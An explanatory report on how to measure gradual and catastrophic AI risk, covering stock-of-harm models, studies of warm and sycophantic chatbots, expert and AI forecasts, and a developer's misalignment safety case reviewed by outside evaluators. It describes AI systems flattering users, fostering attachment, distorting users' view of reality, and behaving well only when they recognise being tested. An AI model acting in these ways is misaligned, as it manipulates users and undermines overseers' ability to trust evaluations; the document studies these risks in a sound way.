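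A state that lives on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil-rich states do now. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports everyone who loses their job to AI, those people depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with humans unable to influence what happens to them, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs, even if no AI ever disobeys an instruction.

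People could remain rich for much of the time they are losing influence, so income is a poor measure of that loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes human agency with a score from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence). It calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to ever regain it. A low score shows that people have lost influence, but not whether they could regain it.

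Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas people who dislike what AI is doing to them may organise, strike or vote for restrictions. The criticism is a little too strong, since Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI-powered policing would weaken protest. But neither estimates how strong the resistance would be, although the outcome depends heavily on it.

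### A stock of harm

A hazard rate requires a specific time at which the harm occurs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes catastrophic risks in terms of a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, these are a capable AI model, the release of a pathogen and mass deaths. A slow loss of influence has no obvious event. An assessor could say that disempowerment occurs when the agency score drops below 0.3, but the date would then depend on an arbitrary number.

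An alternative is to treat harm as a stock, like water in a leaking bath. Harm flows in, and some of it drains away as people adapt, retrain or repair what went wrong. If S is the stock and r is the share that drains away per month, then

change in S per month = inflow − r × S

The stock settles at inflow/r, where recovery equals inflow. With an inflow of one unit a month and a recovery rate of 10% a month, it settles at 10 units. Suppose the stock has reached that level, and that a stock above 15 units is unacceptable.

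| Change | Level at which the stock settles | Time until it passes 15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Never |
| Inflow doubles | 20 | 6.9 months |
| Recovery rate halves | 20 | 13.9 months |
| Inflow doubles, and people double the recovery rate once the stock reaches 12 | 10 | Never |

In the second row, S = 20 − 10e^(−0.1t), where t is the number of months since the inflow doubled. No distinct event marks the day the stock passes 15. The stock rises by about 0.016 units that day, half as fast as just after the inflow doubled, so an observer who waits for harm to accelerate will see the rise slowing.

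The third row would be even harder to notice, because an observer who counts only new harm would see no change while the stock doubled. In the fourth row, the resistance that Jedlička describes prevents the problem, but only if it comes in time. The stock reaches 12 after 2.2 months, which leaves people 4.7 months to react before it passes 15.

The harm can still be reversed after the stock passes the limit. If the inflow returns to one unit, the stock drains back towards 10. The harm becomes permanent if recovery stops, and then even the original inflow would eventually push the stock past any limit. The two conditions in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* correspond to a high stock and a recovery rate of zero. A stock may also have a tipping point if its growth weakens recovery.

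For most social harm, nobody knows the inflow, the recovery rate, or even what a unit of harm would be. The model is more useful for identifying what an assessor would have to find out than for forecasting. Paz similarly recommends simulating regulation to reveal side effects rather than to make predictions.

### Dose and response

Researchers who study poisons or medicines vary the dose and measure the response, so they don't need a harmful event. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a chatbot's warmth in the same way. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to make five versions, ranging from a cold, formal one to one that joked, simulated emotion and tried to build a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version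 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

At the first session, users rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Attachment increased instead. Users of the warmer versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. About 23% of all participants grew more attached to the AI while liking it less. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern.

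Attachment was highest at moderate warmth, so adding up "units of warmth" would misjudge the effect. Repetition also mattered. After a month of conversations, users of the warmer versions were about 6 points keener on future AI companionship. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, warmth made no detectable difference a month later. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to these two groups, so comparing the groups gives weaker evidence than the comparisons within each.

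The month of warm conversations had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. Growing attachment may be an early sign of harm, but this experiment did not show that harm followed.

### Indicators with limits

Assessors can't give a whole society a controlled dose, so they have to rely on indicators. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, the proportion of popular culture created by people, and the complexity of new laws. An assessor could set a limit for each indicator and investigate when it crosses that limit.

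Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, built a related indicator from 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. Claude models rated whether each conversation could distort the user's view of reality, or lead the user to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions. The most common severe risk was distortion of reality, found in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these problems.

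In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues are unsure why, since the kind of user who gives feedback may have changed. Privacy rules also limited them to single conversations, so they could estimate part of the harm being added but not how much had built up in any one person.

### What to record

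*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer may be sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who checks the answers one at a time would approve them all. But over many sessions, the assistant may keep confirming the same account until the user finds other explanations hard to consider.

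To detect such a pattern, Li and colleagues argue, researchers need to record:

- what the system repeats, because repetition can make a claim seem more credible;
- what it omits, such as an explanation that it never offers;
- the timing and order of exchanges, because a request for personal information is more persuasive once the user trusts the system;
- how earlier actions change later ones, including whether old information about the user still affects new answers.

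They also want researchers to distinguish between the system's behaviour, the pattern of use and the effect on the user. Repeated agreement by the system, more frequent requests for advice and lower satisfaction with friends do not prove one another.

The list comes partly from research on social media, where each post in a feed may be acceptable even though the feed as a whole is narrow. Li and colleagues cite a study by Brady and colleagues in which users who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage became more likely to express it later. They also cite a study by Beyens and colleagues in which social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some adolescents, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest, which an average would have hidden. Li and colleagues use social media as a guide to what to measure, but do not assume that AI has the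 same effects. They add that repeated use can help people, and that keeping a full history of someone's conversations creates its own privacy risk.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested some of this over three weeks. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an AI that agreed with them, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times. Users of the agreeable AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral AI. They spent no less time with other people, but their preference for asking friends and family for advice instead of the AI was 0.37 points smaller.

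It isn't clear that these effects accumulated. The change in whom people would ask for advice appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like a single shift than a gradual buildup. Users felt steadily more understood by the agreeable AI, but most of their other ratings of the conversations stayed flat or fell slightly. Three weeks may be too short to show accumulation, and Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects would grow over months or years.

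### Are the indicators arbitrary?

An assessor who is free to choose the indicators, their weights and their limits can produce almost any verdict. Suppose people's share of important decisions falls from 0.8 to 0.6, while their ability to reverse an AI's decision rises from 0.5 to 0.8. With equal weights, the combined agency score rises from 0.65 to 0.70. If the first indicator counts three times as much as the second, the score falls from 0.725 to 0.65.

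The choice of limit matters just as much. When the inflow doubles in the stock example, the alarm goes off after 6.9 months with a limit of 15, after 23 months with a limit of 19, and never with a limit of 21. Kasirzadeh relies on critical thresholds but leaves others to determine their values from expert opinion, past experience and continual monitoring.

Part of this problem is unavoidable because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges, any measure of agency involves judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Sharma and colleagues, for example, would not count the loss of a skill as disempowering unless people need it to understand the world or act on their values. On this view, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered.

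Assessors can still reduce the arbitrariness by reporting indicators separately, setting the limits before they see the data, and dropping any indicator that doesn't predict an outcome most people would call harmful. User approval would probably fail this last test, because people gave Claude more positive ratings than usual in conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment.

### What would have happened without AI?

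Suppose public trust in the courts falls from 60% to 50% during five years of growing AI use. If trust would otherwise have fallen to 52%, AI lowered it by two percentage points, but if trust would have risen to 65%, AI lowered it by 15. The record of trust is the same in both cases, so the record alone can't show how much harm AI caused.

For individuals, a randomised comparison group can provide the missing baseline. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes trials by Liu and colleagues in which people practised fractions with an AI assistant and then lost access to it without warning. They solved 57% of the test problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 73%. This is good evidence of an effect right after the assistant is removed, but not of a lasting loss of skill.

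Studies of longer use tend to have weaker baselines. Margondai, Rader and Rader (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues in which doctors who examine the bowel for growths worked routinely with AI for several months, then found growths less often than before when they worked without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that such a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of anything else that changed in those months. It also describes a 30-month study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. A general decline in ability doesn't easily explain that pattern, but the students chose for themselves whether to use AI.

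The amount of use causes a similar difficulty. Li and colleagues describe a four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues in which the type of chatbot made no significant difference to the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because they were already doing badly. Even the study by Ibrahim and colleagues mainly shows the effect of an agreeable AI compared with a neutral one, because its group without AI answered surveys only at the beginning and the end.

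Researchers can't run a randomised experiment on a whole civilisation, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that many of the systems they want to measure have no external reference point. Countries will adopt AI at different speeds, which allows some comparison, but if competition forces slow adopters to change as well, the comparison will understate AI's effect. A long historical record helps a little, because a lasting departure from a labour share that had been stable for a century would be easier to notice than a change in something that has always fluctuated. It still wouldn't show that AI was the cause.

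### Can a claim of slow harm be refuted?

*Memetic Capture* (2026) calls cultural disempowerment "self-concealing". Culture shapes what people want, so if AI changes the culture, people may never feel that they have lost anything. This could be true, but it is very hard to test, because complaints about AI and contentment with it can both be read as evidence of harm, with contentment taken as a sign of how deep the harm goes. Kulveit and colleagues may face a similar problem when they say that prosperity could mask a loss of influence.

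People also act on their expectations of AI, as Jedlička emphasises. A warning that leads them to resist in time will look like a false alarm, so its supporters can explain any failed prediction by saying that the warning worked.

The best way to measure such harm is to predict effects that can be checked without relying on people to notice the harm, and to say when those effects should appear. Liu and colleagues tested whether participants had become dependent on an assistant by taking it away and counting their correct answers, instead of asking them. Claims about slow harm can fail such tests. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for a fall in intellectual humility and found no significant change, and Kirk and colleagues found no general decline in well-being from warmer chatbots.

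Gradual disempowerment has not yet had a comparable test. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that the idea still needs a formal framework to define it clearly, even for military AI alone. A testable version might predict that, in countries where AI takes over a large share of paid work, changes in public opinion will have less effect on policy within ten years. If public opinion kept its influence in those countries, that would be evidence against the argument. Without a date or a measurable outcome, a claim that people will "eventually" lose control is compatible with anything that happens in the meantime, so an assessor can't use it to estimate risk over any stated period.

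## Where do present estimates of catastrophic AI risk come from?

Several groups publish probabilities of an AI catastrophe by a stated date. No such catastrophe has happened, so they can't get these figures by counting past cases. Some groups model how the harm would come about and estimate each step, and others ask experts or AI systems for a direct forecast. Some AI developers publish no probability and instead argue from a list of claims to a verdict such as "low".

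### From a system's features to a band of risk

Probabilistic risk assessment splits a disaster into smaller events whose probabilities are easier to estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces its first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study's analysts used two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts with the disaster, such as damage to a reactor's core, and works backwards to the broken parts and human errors that could combine to cause it. An event tree starts with an early mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and branches each time a safety system works or fails. From the probabilities of the branches, analysts can calculate how often the mishap should lead to disaster.

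Both diagrams work best for machines whose parts fail in known ways. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can easily break a modern AI model into such parts. Their version of the method starts with "aspects" of the system: its capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the areas of life it could affect. The assessor traces pathways forwards from an aspect to the harm it could cause, and backwards from a harm to whatever would make it possible. The assessor considers incompetence as well as skill, since an agent may leak a file through carelessness or by breaking into a system.

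One example is an AI system that gains access to sensitive information without permission. The assessor works out how the system might get in, then tests which routes it can exploit. Suppose the assessor puts the chance of a break-in within a year between 1% and 10%, and the chance that a break-in leads to serious harm between 10% and 100%. Multiplying these hypothetical figures gives a chance of serious harm within the year between 0.1% and 10%. The assessor also chooses a band for severity and writes down the assumptions, and a workbook combines the results for all pathways in a report card.

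Wisakanto and colleagues reasonably prefer bands because there is no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate exact probabilities, but the bands widen quickly. If two steps are each uncertain by a factor of ten, the answer is uncertain by a factor of 100, and with four such steps it could be uncertain by a factor of 10,000. A report card also describes the system at the time of the assessment, so the assessor must repeat it when the system or its permissions change.

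### Multiplying the steps of an attack

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, aims to estimate a more specific quantity, the expected damage per year. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, the method that Murray and colleagues published in 2025 combines three inputs: how often somebody attempts a certain kind of attack, the probability that an attempt gets through every step, and the damage if it does. Analysts take a baseline from historical data. Experts then estimate how much each input would change if the attackers had an AI model with a given score on a relevant benchmark. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks, using scores from the cybersecurity benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench.

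A hypothetical example shows how the calculation works.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of success at each of three steps | 20% | 30% |
| Successful attacks per year | 8 | 81 |
| Yearly damage at $5 million per success | $40 million | $405 million |

The damage grows tenfold even though no input more than doubles, because the increases multiply. In a real model, each input is a curve that reflects how unsure the experts are. A computer draws one value from each curve, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times to produce a range of plausible results.

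According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. An AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack requires three steps, and the AI is equally likely to be weak, with a 10% chance of success at each step, or strong, with a 50% chance. The average for each step is 30%, so an analyst who treats the steps as independent gets 2.7% for the whole attack. But the same AI performs all three steps, so the correct figure is the average of the weak AI's 0.1% and the strong AI's 12.5%, or 6.3%. Correcting for this is laborious, since a risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related.

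The model produces a yearly figure but describes conditions at a single point in time. It assumes a typical attack against defenders who do not adapt. In practice, defenders install patches and attackers change tactics, sometimes within hours. Analysts could add these reactions to the model, but they would need many more estimates. They could instead replace the model frequently, but experts doubt that the field has enough people to do so.

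Jackson and other colleagues have proposed a different approach that uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects and each effect has a probability for every combination of its causes. The analyst calculates the probability that a threat has crossed a level at which a government should act, for example by ordering an audit, rather than following an attack step by step. The network can include defences as causes, and the analyst can update it as new evidence arrives.

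The main limitation of a Bayesian network for changing systems is that its arrows cannot form a loop. To represent an attack that prompts a better defence, which then prompts a new kind of attack, the analyst has to extend the network, for example with separate variables for each period. The number of probabilities also grows quickly as causes are added. A yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes requires 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to estimate most of them from very little data.

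### What 22 experts could not settle

The comparison of these two approaches comes from a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It isn't a neutral comparison, because developers of both approaches helped to write the paper. The paper covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and some forms of loss of control, and reviews five research traditions:

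- Probabilistic risk assessment provides a tested way to combine probabilities, but it assumes that people can list the failures in advance.
- The literature on catastrophic AI risk provides detailed scenarios, but few methods for assigning them probabilities.
- Cybersecurity has established methods for estimating losses, but these assume human attackers with fairly stable habits.
- Bayesian networks make causes explicit, but large ones are hard to fill with reliable numbers.
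- Work on intolerable risks, inspired partly by the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, says which outcomes nobody should accept. In AI policy it often depends on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which different people can interpret differently.

The participants disagreed about how detailed a model should be. A detailed model can show how the steps of an attack depend on one another, but when the data are so poor, the extra detail may only make guesses look precise, and many participants doubted that it was worthwhile.

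Participants also disagreed about whose judgement to use. Few specialists understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, might replace them for some questions, but it is unclear whether they can judge how much an AI model helps with one technical step of an attack. Murray and colleagues tried using language models as simulated experts. Some participants distrusted this technique because it is new and nobody has shown that its estimates are accurate. Others were keen to test it because human experts are expensive and hard to find.

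The experts agreed more on the limits of the evidence. They saw benchmarks as evidence that a capability exists, not of how likely people are to use it for harm. Because analysts can model only some scenarios, many present results may be lower bounds. For example, if the chosen scenarios account for a third of the risk, the true figure is three times the published one. The experts were also beginning to agree that the field needs several models, partly because a model that shows which safeguard works best may be a poor guide to whether the total risk is acceptable.

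These gaps matter legally because the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what counts as state of the art.

### Asking people and AI models for a probability

A survey can produce an estimate without a causal model. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the panel's experts put the probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. They gave the last two figures in May and June 2026.

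Experts are given a question with a definition and a deadline, and they answer with a probability. Each expert privately decides which scenarios matter and how likely each step is, so readers can't check the reasoning as they could check SaferAI's. However, experts can allow for things that no model includes, such as future laws or new kinds of AI. They account for time by giving a separate probability for each deadline.

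In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began putting similar questions to AI models in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). AIRO uses the four models that score highest on an index of AI capability, with at most one from each model family. The first four were Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale. AIRO reports the median of the four and repeats the process every week.

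On 10 September, AIRO put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The four models' individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), and one of them was lower than the human experts' forecast.

AIRO also links risk to the pace of progress. Each model forecasts how capable the best AI will be in six months, then estimates the risk if progress is faster or slower than expected. When the models assumed faster progress (the 75th percentile of their forecasts), the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

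The institute trusts these forecasts mainly because an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of forecasting accuracy. This is good evidence that AI models can forecast ordinary questions, but weaker evidence that they can forecast catastrophes. If a model gives events a 0.1% chance when the true probability is 1%, researchers would need roughly a thousand such forecasts to expose the error. About ten of the events would then happen, instead of the one that the forecasts implied.

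Jackson and colleagues are also concerned that people are asking AI models to judge the danger of AI models. As the models become more aware of being assessed, their answers may become less reliable. Some of the movement in AIRO could also come from changing which models make the forecasts. If a new model that gave 7.5% replaced Opus 5, the median for 2050 would rise from 6% to at least 6.75%, even if a catastrophe had become no more likely.

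### Yearly hazards behind the forecasts

Forecasts with different deadlines are easier to compare as hazard rates. A probability P corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − P). The experts' forecast of 0.3% by 2030 gives 0.0030, and their forecast of 2% by 2050 gives 0.0202. The difference of 0.0172, spread over the 20 years from 2031 to 2050, is 0.086% a year. The table assumes that every deadline falls at the end of its year and that the experts' forecasts start in mid-2026.

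| Period | Experts, per year | AIRO, per year |
|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | No separate forecast | 0.01% |
| Until the end of 2030 | 0.07% | 0.14% (after the first 12 months) |
| 2031–2050 | 0.09% | 0.29% |
| 2051–2100 | 0.06% | 0.14% |

The experts' hazard rate is nearly flat and stays below 0.1% a year. They may still expect the danger to change over time, because their forecasts would also give a flat rate if each of them expected one dangerous decade followed by safety but didn't know which decade it would be.

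AIRO's hazard rate rises about fourteenfold after the first year, peaks between 2031 and 2050, and then falls by half. Treating the 12-month forecast as a constant yearly rate would give a probability of about 0.04% by the end of 2030, less than a tenth of AIRO's figure for that date. These rates are approximate because the medians for different deadlines may come from different models.

AIRO and the panel also forecast catastrophes from any cause. AIRO's figure for 2050 is 8.5% and the experts' is 4.2%. If one subtracts the cumulative hazard from AI, what remains is a probability of about 2.7% for AIRO and 2.2% for the experts. They nearly agree about the other dangers, then, and most of the gap between them is about AI. (The comparison is rough, since the two groups answered similar but not identical questions.)

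A fixed deadline also makes it easy to misread an unchanged forecast. At a constant hazard rate, the experts' estimate of 0.3% by the end of 2030 should fall to about 0.23% by mid-2027, because a year less will remain before the deadline. If they still estimate 0.3% then, the yearly hazard they expect will have risen by more than a quarter.

### Do the forecasters mean the same event?

AIRO counts an event as a catastrophe only if it kills at least 10% of the world's population, which is more than 800 million people. Under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, a risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to an event that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Two people who expect the same events could therefore give very different probabilities of an "AI catastrophe" if they use different definitions.

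The cause of a catastrophe can also be ambiguous. AIRO's forecast covers catastrophes in which AI is the "proximate cause". In Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulative risk, an AI-driven cyberattack causes blackouts, followed by riots and wars. One forecaster might attribute the deaths to AI and another to the wars. AIRO has a separate forecast for AI-enabled human disempowerment, so a forecaster who mainly fears a gradual loss of influence could give a high figure for that and a low one for catastrophe. For smaller incidents, AIRO also counts illness and economic damage, so an incident that kills nobody but costs $220 billion reaches the same threshold as one that kills 100,000 people.

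Some people who build AI give far higher estimates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. If "a few decades" means 20 to 40 years, the hazard rate is between 0.7% and 1.4% a year, roughly nine to seventeen times the experts' average rate up to 2050. Amodei's figure would match the experts' rate only if it covered about 350 years, so the vague deadline cannot explain the gap.

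A different definition of the event might explain the disagreement. The institute's source is a September 2025 Axios article about Amodei's "p(doom)", a slang term that people use for several outcomes besides extinction. If Amodei did mean extinction, the difference in definitions makes the disagreement larger, because AIRO's definition of catastrophe, the death of at least 10% of humanity, includes extinction. Amodei's probability of such a catastrophe would then have to be at least 25%. If Amodei meant something broader, such as a permanent loss of human control, the two figures could be compatible.

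Estimates can also seem to disagree because they depend on different conditions. The AI Futures Project's example of 75% applies only if a full-speed takeoff happens, so an expert who gave such a takeoff a 2% chance by 2050 could accept the 75% and still put the overall risk from it at 1.5%. It helps to ask forecasters separately how likely the dangerous situation is and how dangerous it would be, because two people who both put the overall risk at 2% may disagree about both.

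### Anthropic's chain of claims

A developer's risk report is closer to a legal argument than to a forecast. In the report that it published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic considers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concentrates on two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2, and describes the situation on 15 July. Its case that the risk from misalignment is low consists of eight claims, which in plainer words are:

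1. The models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm covertly.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about has a low expected harm.
3. Severe misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that affects a model's behaviour in general, is very unlikely.
4. Severe unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain contexts has a low expected harm.
5. If known or context-dependent misalignment did threaten a catastrophe, safeguards would probably prevent it.
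6. If unnoticed general misalignment threatened one, safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent it.
7. Anthropic has considered the relevant threats well enough.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately trains a model to be misaligned is low.

Anthropic is less confident in its safeguards against unnoticed general misalignment than in those against the other kinds, so its case on that danger relies heavily on the third claim. It supports this claim with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong, the way it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. It calls the danger "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each argument alone, and "very unlikely" based on all four together.

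The four arguments are much stronger together than individually only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and each argument is three times as likely to look reassuring for a safe model as for a misaligned one. Four independent arguments would reduce the probability of misalignment to 1.2%. If all four depended on the same assumption, they would count as one argument and reduce the probability only to 25%. The actual arguments may partly overlap, because a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could make both the alignment tests and the record of earlier models look better than they should. Anthropic lists models' awareness of being tested among the limitations of its case.

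The report also warns that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". This weakens the argument from earlier models' good record, which may not carry over to a larger successor. It also limits how long the report's conclusion can hold, since the eight claims contain no hazard rate that a reader could extend to the next six months. Anthropic accounts for changes in risk over time mainly by writing a new report.

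Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" in its previous report to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It has no plan to release Model 2, but an unreleased model can still cause harm inside the company, where Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is more likely to start.

Another revision shows that an assessment can be wrong from the start. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop a model from helping make biological weapons did not run on the contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic did not know this when it assessed the biological risk in its February report, and it revised the assessment in August. The safeguard was already missing in February, so the revision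 did not reflect a later change in the system.

### How quickly the August report aged

Anthropic's rating for automated AI research stayed at "low" in August 2026, though with less certainty. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on cybersecurity, one reason for the added uncertainty was that the best task-based tests had saturated, meaning the models scored too high for the tests to register further improvement. Estimating how much AI was speeding up research at the company therefore became more important.

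METR found that Anthropic's public report understated how much AI had accelerated the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version that METR read. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

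The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold at a factor of two. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

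METR examined internal data from 12 August to 29 October, and most of its team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On 10 November, less than three months after publishing the report, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company based this conclusion on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called that assessment uncertain.

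The factor of two is uncertain. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not have been surprised by a true factor of 1.3 or 3. Its subjective estimate was that roughly 80% of the increase in October was due to AI.

Outsiders can't easily check the conclusion either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic redacted nothing from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), although it had the right to. But they worked only from the company's internal report.

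METR had also reviewed the February report's section on automated research. In May, METR (2026) published the original review and an updated version. It expected Anthropic to make changes to the public report similar to those anticipated in the updated version.

Faster progress makes such reports and forecasts go out of date sooner. If capabilities now improve twice as fast, the six months between Anthropic's reports contain as much progress as a year did before. The expert panel answered in May and June, and AIRO's first figures date from September, so neither forecast could account for METR's findings. AIRO can include them in its next weekly run, but the panel's figures will stay out of date until someone asks the experts again.

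### The case against numbers, and the reply

Critics of numerical estimates can point out that nobody can check them. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, and years without one provide little evidence. Ten years without a catastrophe would be about 99% likely at the experts' hazard rate and 90% likely at 1% a year, so observing them would shift the odds between the two estimates by only about 10%.

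The results also depend on guesses, and Jackson and colleagues warn that small changes in these guesses can change the results greatly. A figure such as 0.47% looks precise even when the forecasters behind it disagree widely. Analysts may also focus on dangers they have data for and neglect unfamiliar ones, so even a carefully calculated total could leave out the most important scenario.

Some people object to the idea of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. They think it is wrong to weigh a small chance of mass death against the benefits of a product, whatever the numbers are. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons similarly prohibit these weapons outright instead of setting a tolerable yearly risk.

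Defenders of numerical estimates reply that people have to decide anyway. A company that releases a model has judged the risk acceptable, whether or not it wrote down a figure, and without a figure others will find it harder to see where they disagree. Jackson and colleagues add that building a risk model is useful before anyone fills in the probabilities, because it exposes hidden assumptions and shows which steps of an attack are hardest. They expect risk models to give decision-makers enough information to choose reasonably, not to predict the future perfectly.

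Risk models with different totals can still support the same decision. Suppose one model estimates the yearly damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks at $40 million and another at $400 million, but both find that stricter identity checks would prevent half of it and staff training a tenth. A company can choose the identity checks without knowing which total is right. But if a regulator has set a limit of $100 million, the company needs to know the total, because the system may run only if the lower estimate is right.

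The reply is therefore stronger for choosing between safeguards than for deciding whether a system is safe enough. For comparing risk with a limit, Jackson and colleagues suggest cautious assumptions and upper bounds, which are hard to obtain from models that cover only some of the scenarios. Touzet and colleagues, whose work accompanies SaferAI's method, would use probabilities for most risks but require guarantees against events unacceptable at any probability. Wisakanto and colleagues also regard proof as the most dependable assurance, but acknowledge that no current method can completely guarantee safety.

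## How should changing risk be reported to decision-makers?

The same risk can sound mild or alarming to an official or manager, depending on the period and number of companies the estimate covers. For example, the AI Futures Project suggests limiting existential risk to 1% per company per month. A company at that limit every month for a year would have an 11.4% chance of causing an existential catastrophe (1 − 0.99¹²).

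| Period | One company at the limit | Three companies at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1% | 3.0% |
| One year | 11.4% | 30.4% |
| Five years | 45.3% | 83.6% |

The last column assumes that the companies' risks are independent. If a shared weakness made all three fail together, the yearly figure could be as low as 11.4%. If no two could fail in the same year, it would be 34.1%.

The number of companies matters as much as the period. A fourth company at the same limit would raise the yearly total to 38.3% without any company breaking the rule. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) points out that debates about AI risk management often focus on each company's own procedures, while society bears the combined risk from all of them. To keep the total from three companies to at most 1% a year, a government would have to hold each to about 0.028% a month.

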